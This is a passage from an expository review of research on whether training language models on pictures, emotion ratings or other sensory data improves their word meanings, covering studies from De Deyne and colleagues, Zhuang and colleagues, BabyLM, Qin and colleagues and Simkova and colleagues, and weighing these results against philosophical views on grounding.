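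De Deyne and colleagues compared these models with people who saw three words of the same kind, such as "falcon", "flamingo" and "penguin", and picked the two most closely related. They also used several existing collections of similarity ratings. They had no photographs for abstract words such as "envy", so they added nine numbers based on people's ratings of how pleasant, exciting and dominant each word seemed. The table gives some of the correlations with people's judgements.

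| What people compared | Information added | Text alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three concrete words of one kind | pictures | .64 | .75 |
| Three concrete words of one kind | emotion | .64 | .68 |
| Three abstract words of one kind | emotion | .62 | .74 |
| Pairs of objects, any kinds | pictures | .73 | .82 |
| Pairs of objects of the same kind | pictures | .46 | .61 |
| Pairs of abstract verbs | emotion | .28 | .47 |

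Pictures helped most when people compared things of the same kind. Text is usually enough to tell a dove from a hammer, but telling a dove from a pigeon depends more on how they look. This may be one reason Studdiford and colleagues, whose 128 objects came from many categories, found no benefit from training on images.

For abstract words, the whole gain came from emotion ratings, and the study could not test whether pictures would have helped. The ratings are also odd as sensory data, since they came from people who read the words and reported how they felt. Later text-only models such as GPT-3.5 could supply much of this information, so text contains it even though word2vec did not capture it and De Deyne and colleagues had to add it separately.

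Their method slightly favours the combined models. They chose the weight $\beta$ that best matched the judgements they were predicting, and since a weight of zero gives the text model alone, the best mixture could hardly do worse than text. A gain of .12 is probably too large for this alone to explain. The vision network was also trained on photographs that people had sorted into named categories, so its output reflected some human classification as well as appearance.

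Pictures also helped less when the embeddings were trained on more text. Adding them raised the correlation for concrete words by .13 with embeddings trained on 6 billion words, but by only .06 with embeddings trained on 840 billion. The gain from adding emotion for abstract words barely changed, at .18 and .17. The two bodies of text differed in kind as well as size, but the result suggests that enough text can replace some of what pictures provide.

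### Learning from few words

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, controlled the amount of text directly. They trained small language models from scratch on image captions, varying the amount from about 64,000 words to 32 million. (Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13.) The main versions were:

- a text-only model, which learned to predict the next word of each caption;
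- a model with the same task that also received the picture;
- a model that received the picture with one word from the caption at a time, and so never learned which words occur together.

The pictures passed through a vision network trained on unlabelled photographs, without any text. This avoids the problem of human categories in De Deyne and colleagues' study.

When captions were scarce, the model that learned from pictures and single words did better than the text-only model at judging how related two words are and at predicting features of things, such as that apples are edible. It was worse at identifying relations such as opposites or parts and wholes, and it learned almost nothing about which words were nouns or verbs. With the largest set of captions, the text-only model matched or beat it even on the tests where pictures had helped.

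This comparison changes two things at once, because the single-word model gets pictures but no sentences. A closer comparison is between the text-only model and the one given whole captions with pictures, and there the pictures helped only slightly. With the most data, the two models produced almost identical judgments of word relatedness. This is likely because both were learning to predict words. When the earlier words of a caption already make the next one easy to predict, training does little to make the model use the picture.

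Two other ways of combining pictures with whole captions did no better. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the two sources of information compete in current designs. They also tested whether models scored sensible sentences, such as one about wearing shoes, higher than altered ones, such as one about eating shoes. Training with pictures did not help, and some models trained that way did worse.

The single-word model's results still show what information pictures contain. Its judgements were closer to people's for concrete words than for abstract ones, while the text-only model's were equally close for both. It did worse than the text-only model on verbs, probably because a still photograph shows little of an action. More surprisingly, its judgements of colour words were also unlike people's. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people treat "red" and "blue" as related because both are colours,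 while the model separated them because they look different. A human-like concept therefore seems to need more than appearance, even for colour.

Other work suggests that the competition may depend on the method. *Language with Vision* (2022) started with finished text embeddings and adjusted them using pictures. This improved their match with people's similarity ratings when the embeddings came from small collections of text, and the method also improved embeddings that other researchers had trained. Learning the words first and adding pictures afterwards may prevent one source from crowding out the other, but the study doesn't show how much a model trained on as much text as GPT-4 would gain.

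### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes the second round, in which one track allowed unlimited pictures alongside up to 100 million words. The organisers supplied about 2.9 million pictures with 50 million words of captions, plus 50 million words of other text such as speech to children and stories. They tested the models on language alone as well as on pictures, partly to find out whether pictures made language easier to learn.

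No entry in the multimodal track beat the organisers' own baseline models. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) gives this as the reason for no longer running a separate multimodal track, although participants may still use pictures. In the first round, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), entries in a track that allowed data other than language tended to score worse than entries limited to 10 million words of text.

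These results show only that nobody in the competition found a very effective way to use pictures, not that pictures don't help. The baselines in the multimodal track were targets for entrants to beat, so failing to beat them isn't a comparison of learning with and without vision. The suggested text also differed between tracks. Half the words in the multimodal collection were captions, while the text-only collection had twice as much speech, fiction and other ordinary writing. A model trained on the multimodal collection could do worse at conversation or grammar simply because captions are a poor source of both.

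Captions are also much easier to learn from than what a baby sees and hears, because a caption describes its picture, while a parent may talk about lunch as the baby looks at the cat. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) sets a challenge using video recorded from infants' point of view, in which speech and images are only loosely connected. Entrants may not use any other data, even to train the vision network. A successful model must learn to connect words with what it sees, without doing worse at language than a model trained only on the language data or worse at vision than one trained only on the images. The organisers think models may need better learning methods rather than more data.

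### Having a relation and using it

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven text-only models with versions that developers had trained further on pictures. One pair was Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave both models in each pair only text, to test whether the training on pictures had changed how they performed on it.

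They studied taxonomic relations, such as the relation between dogs, mammals and animals. One test used direct questions about these relations, like "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" In the other, a model read a description of a scene, such as one with a dog on a surfboard, and had to say whether the scene contained any mammals. The description never used the word "mammal", so the model had to use the fact that dogs are mammals. In both tests, a model got credit only if it also correctly answered four versions of the question in which an unrelated word, such as "fruit", replaced the right category.

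On the direct questions, the two models in most pairs scored about the same. On the questions about scenes, the model trained on pictures did better in six of the seven pairs. So both models in a pair generally had the relation, but the one trained on pictures was better at using it.

The models' internal states fit this account. Qin and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare how the two members of each pair arranged words in a hierarchy of categories. Training on pictures had hardly changed the overall arrangement. The two arrangements correlated at .95 or more in every pair, and each matched WordNet about equally well, at roughly .4.

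The differences appeared when the models processed a question. In the Qwen2.5 pair, Qin and colleagues measured how much more similar the state for "dog" in the description was to the state for "mammal" in the question than to the states for unrelated words. Larger gaps in similarity were associated with more correct answers, often more strongly in the model trained on pictures. That model's states also distinguished more clearly between questions about the right category and questions about unrelated ones. These results are correlations, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, and don't show that the changed states produced the better answers.

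It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from pictures. Developers usually train such models on text that accompanies the pictures, including many questions about scenes, and practice with those questions could help with written scenes too. Three of the seven models had trained on the collection of picture questions from which the test was made. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, Qin and colleagues removed the scene descriptions, and most models then did little better than guessing. Practice with the format could still have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The two pairs with the clearest improvement included none of the three models trained on that collection, and the only model that failed to improve was one of the three.

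Two other pairs were Llama models, and Meta had left their language weights unchanged when it added images, so any difference on plain text within either pair is hard to attribute to the images. The remaining pairs are more informative, but none had a control model given the same further training without the images.

To look for a more direct effect of vision, Qin and colleagues measured how much the members of each category look alike. Horses resemble other equines, for example, while fish and cows are both vertebrates but look very different. Qwen2.5-VL did better on questions about categories whose members looked more alike (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19). The slope for the text-only Qwen2.5 was too small to distinguish from zero (0.23, standard error 0.17). But the difference between the two slopes is only slightly larger than its standard error, so this is only weak evidence that pictures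 helped.

If the result holds up, its importance depends on what counts as part of a concept. Someone who thinks a concept is a position in a hierarchy can say that adding pictures did not change the concept of a dog. Harman and Block would disagree, because for them a concept's role includes the inferences a thinker actually draws. A model that more reliably infers "there is a mammal" from "there is a dog" has a somewhat richer role for "dog", even if it could already answer a direct question about whether dogs are mammals.

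### Vision networks that learn from language

Researchers can also start with vision and add language. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), Simkova, Doerig and colleagues asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs of everyday scenes on a screen so that similar ones were close together. In another session, the same people arranged written captions of the scenes. The average arrangements for photographs and captions correlated at .78. Individual people's arrangements correlated at only .16, so the close match is between group averages, in which personal differences and errors largely cancel out.

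The researchers then compared two kinds of vision network with the same design, training photographs and random starting points. One kind learned to name the categories of things in a scene. The other learned to produce the embedding that MPNet, a language model for representing sentences, gives to the scene's caption. The networks trained on language embeddings matched people's arrangements better, for both photographs and captions. Because the comparison was closely matched, it is good evidence that the relations MPNet learned from text match how people compare scenes better than category labels do.

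The language-trained networks also matched people's arrangements of photographs better than MPNet's own embeddings did, but they had no such advantage for arrangements of captions. The simplest explanation is that the photographs supplied information the captions left out. A caption might mention two people on a beach but not the colour of the sky or how far apart they are standing. People arranging photographs could use these details, as could a network that received the photographs, but people arranging captions could not. The result doesn't show that vision changed the meaning of any word, and the networks differed from MPNet in design as well as input.

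Simkova and colleagues also used the arrangements to predict brain activity in eight other people who had looked at the photographs. Arrangements of captions predicted activity in visual areas almost as well as arrangements of photographs did, with peak correlations of .35 and .36. This held when the researchers used only people who had arranged the captions before seeing any photographs. Even a short description therefore preserves many of the relations that matter to the later stages of human vision. However, the people reading the captions were sighted, so they may have imagined the scenes.

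### Sound, touch and action

Vision is a convenient sense to add because the internet contains billions of captioned photographs. De Deyne and colleagues noted in 2021 that most multimodal models of word meaning used vision, and mentioned work by Douwe Kiela and Stephen Clark (2015) that combined language with sound. The results for photographs may not apply to other senses. Written descriptions of a violin's tone or the feel of wet sand may leave out more than descriptions of a lemon's colour do. If so, hearing or touch would add more than vision does.

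Action is the most important case because text-only models have had persistent trouble with ratings of movement and because Harnad thinks grounding requires action. Zhuang and colleagues' result for verbs shows that still photographs can help only a little. Video would show how someone throws a ball, but a model that only watched would never have to adjust its own throw. To test what action adds, researchers would need to compare a robot that learns by acting with an otherwise identical system that learns from recordings of the same actions.

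### How the predictions fare

The enrichment claim predicts gradual improvement, mostly for concepts in which appearance matters. De Deyne and colleagues' gains for objects of the same kind fit this well, as does the link with concreteness in Zhuang and colleagues' single-word model. Qin and colleagues found that the arrangement of categories was almost complete before pictures were added, which counts against the idea that pictures make a meaningless system meaningful by reorganising its concepts. But the enrichment claim also suggests that pictures will generally help, and models that learned from whole captions and pictures together gained very little. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that a new sense enriches a concept only if the system uses it. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because any failure could be due to the training method.

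Chalmers expects little or no gain on text tasks once two models have the same information. His view fits the findings that pictures help less as the amount of text increases and that vision networks beat MPNet only where the pictures contained extra information. Qin and colleagues' scene questions may be an exception, since one model in a pair did better even though both received the same descriptions. But that model had received more training, from pictures and the text that came with them. The captions in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments are too short for a proper test of his view, which would need full written descriptions.

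Harnad's position is compatible with all these results, because none of these models learned by acting on the things it had words for.
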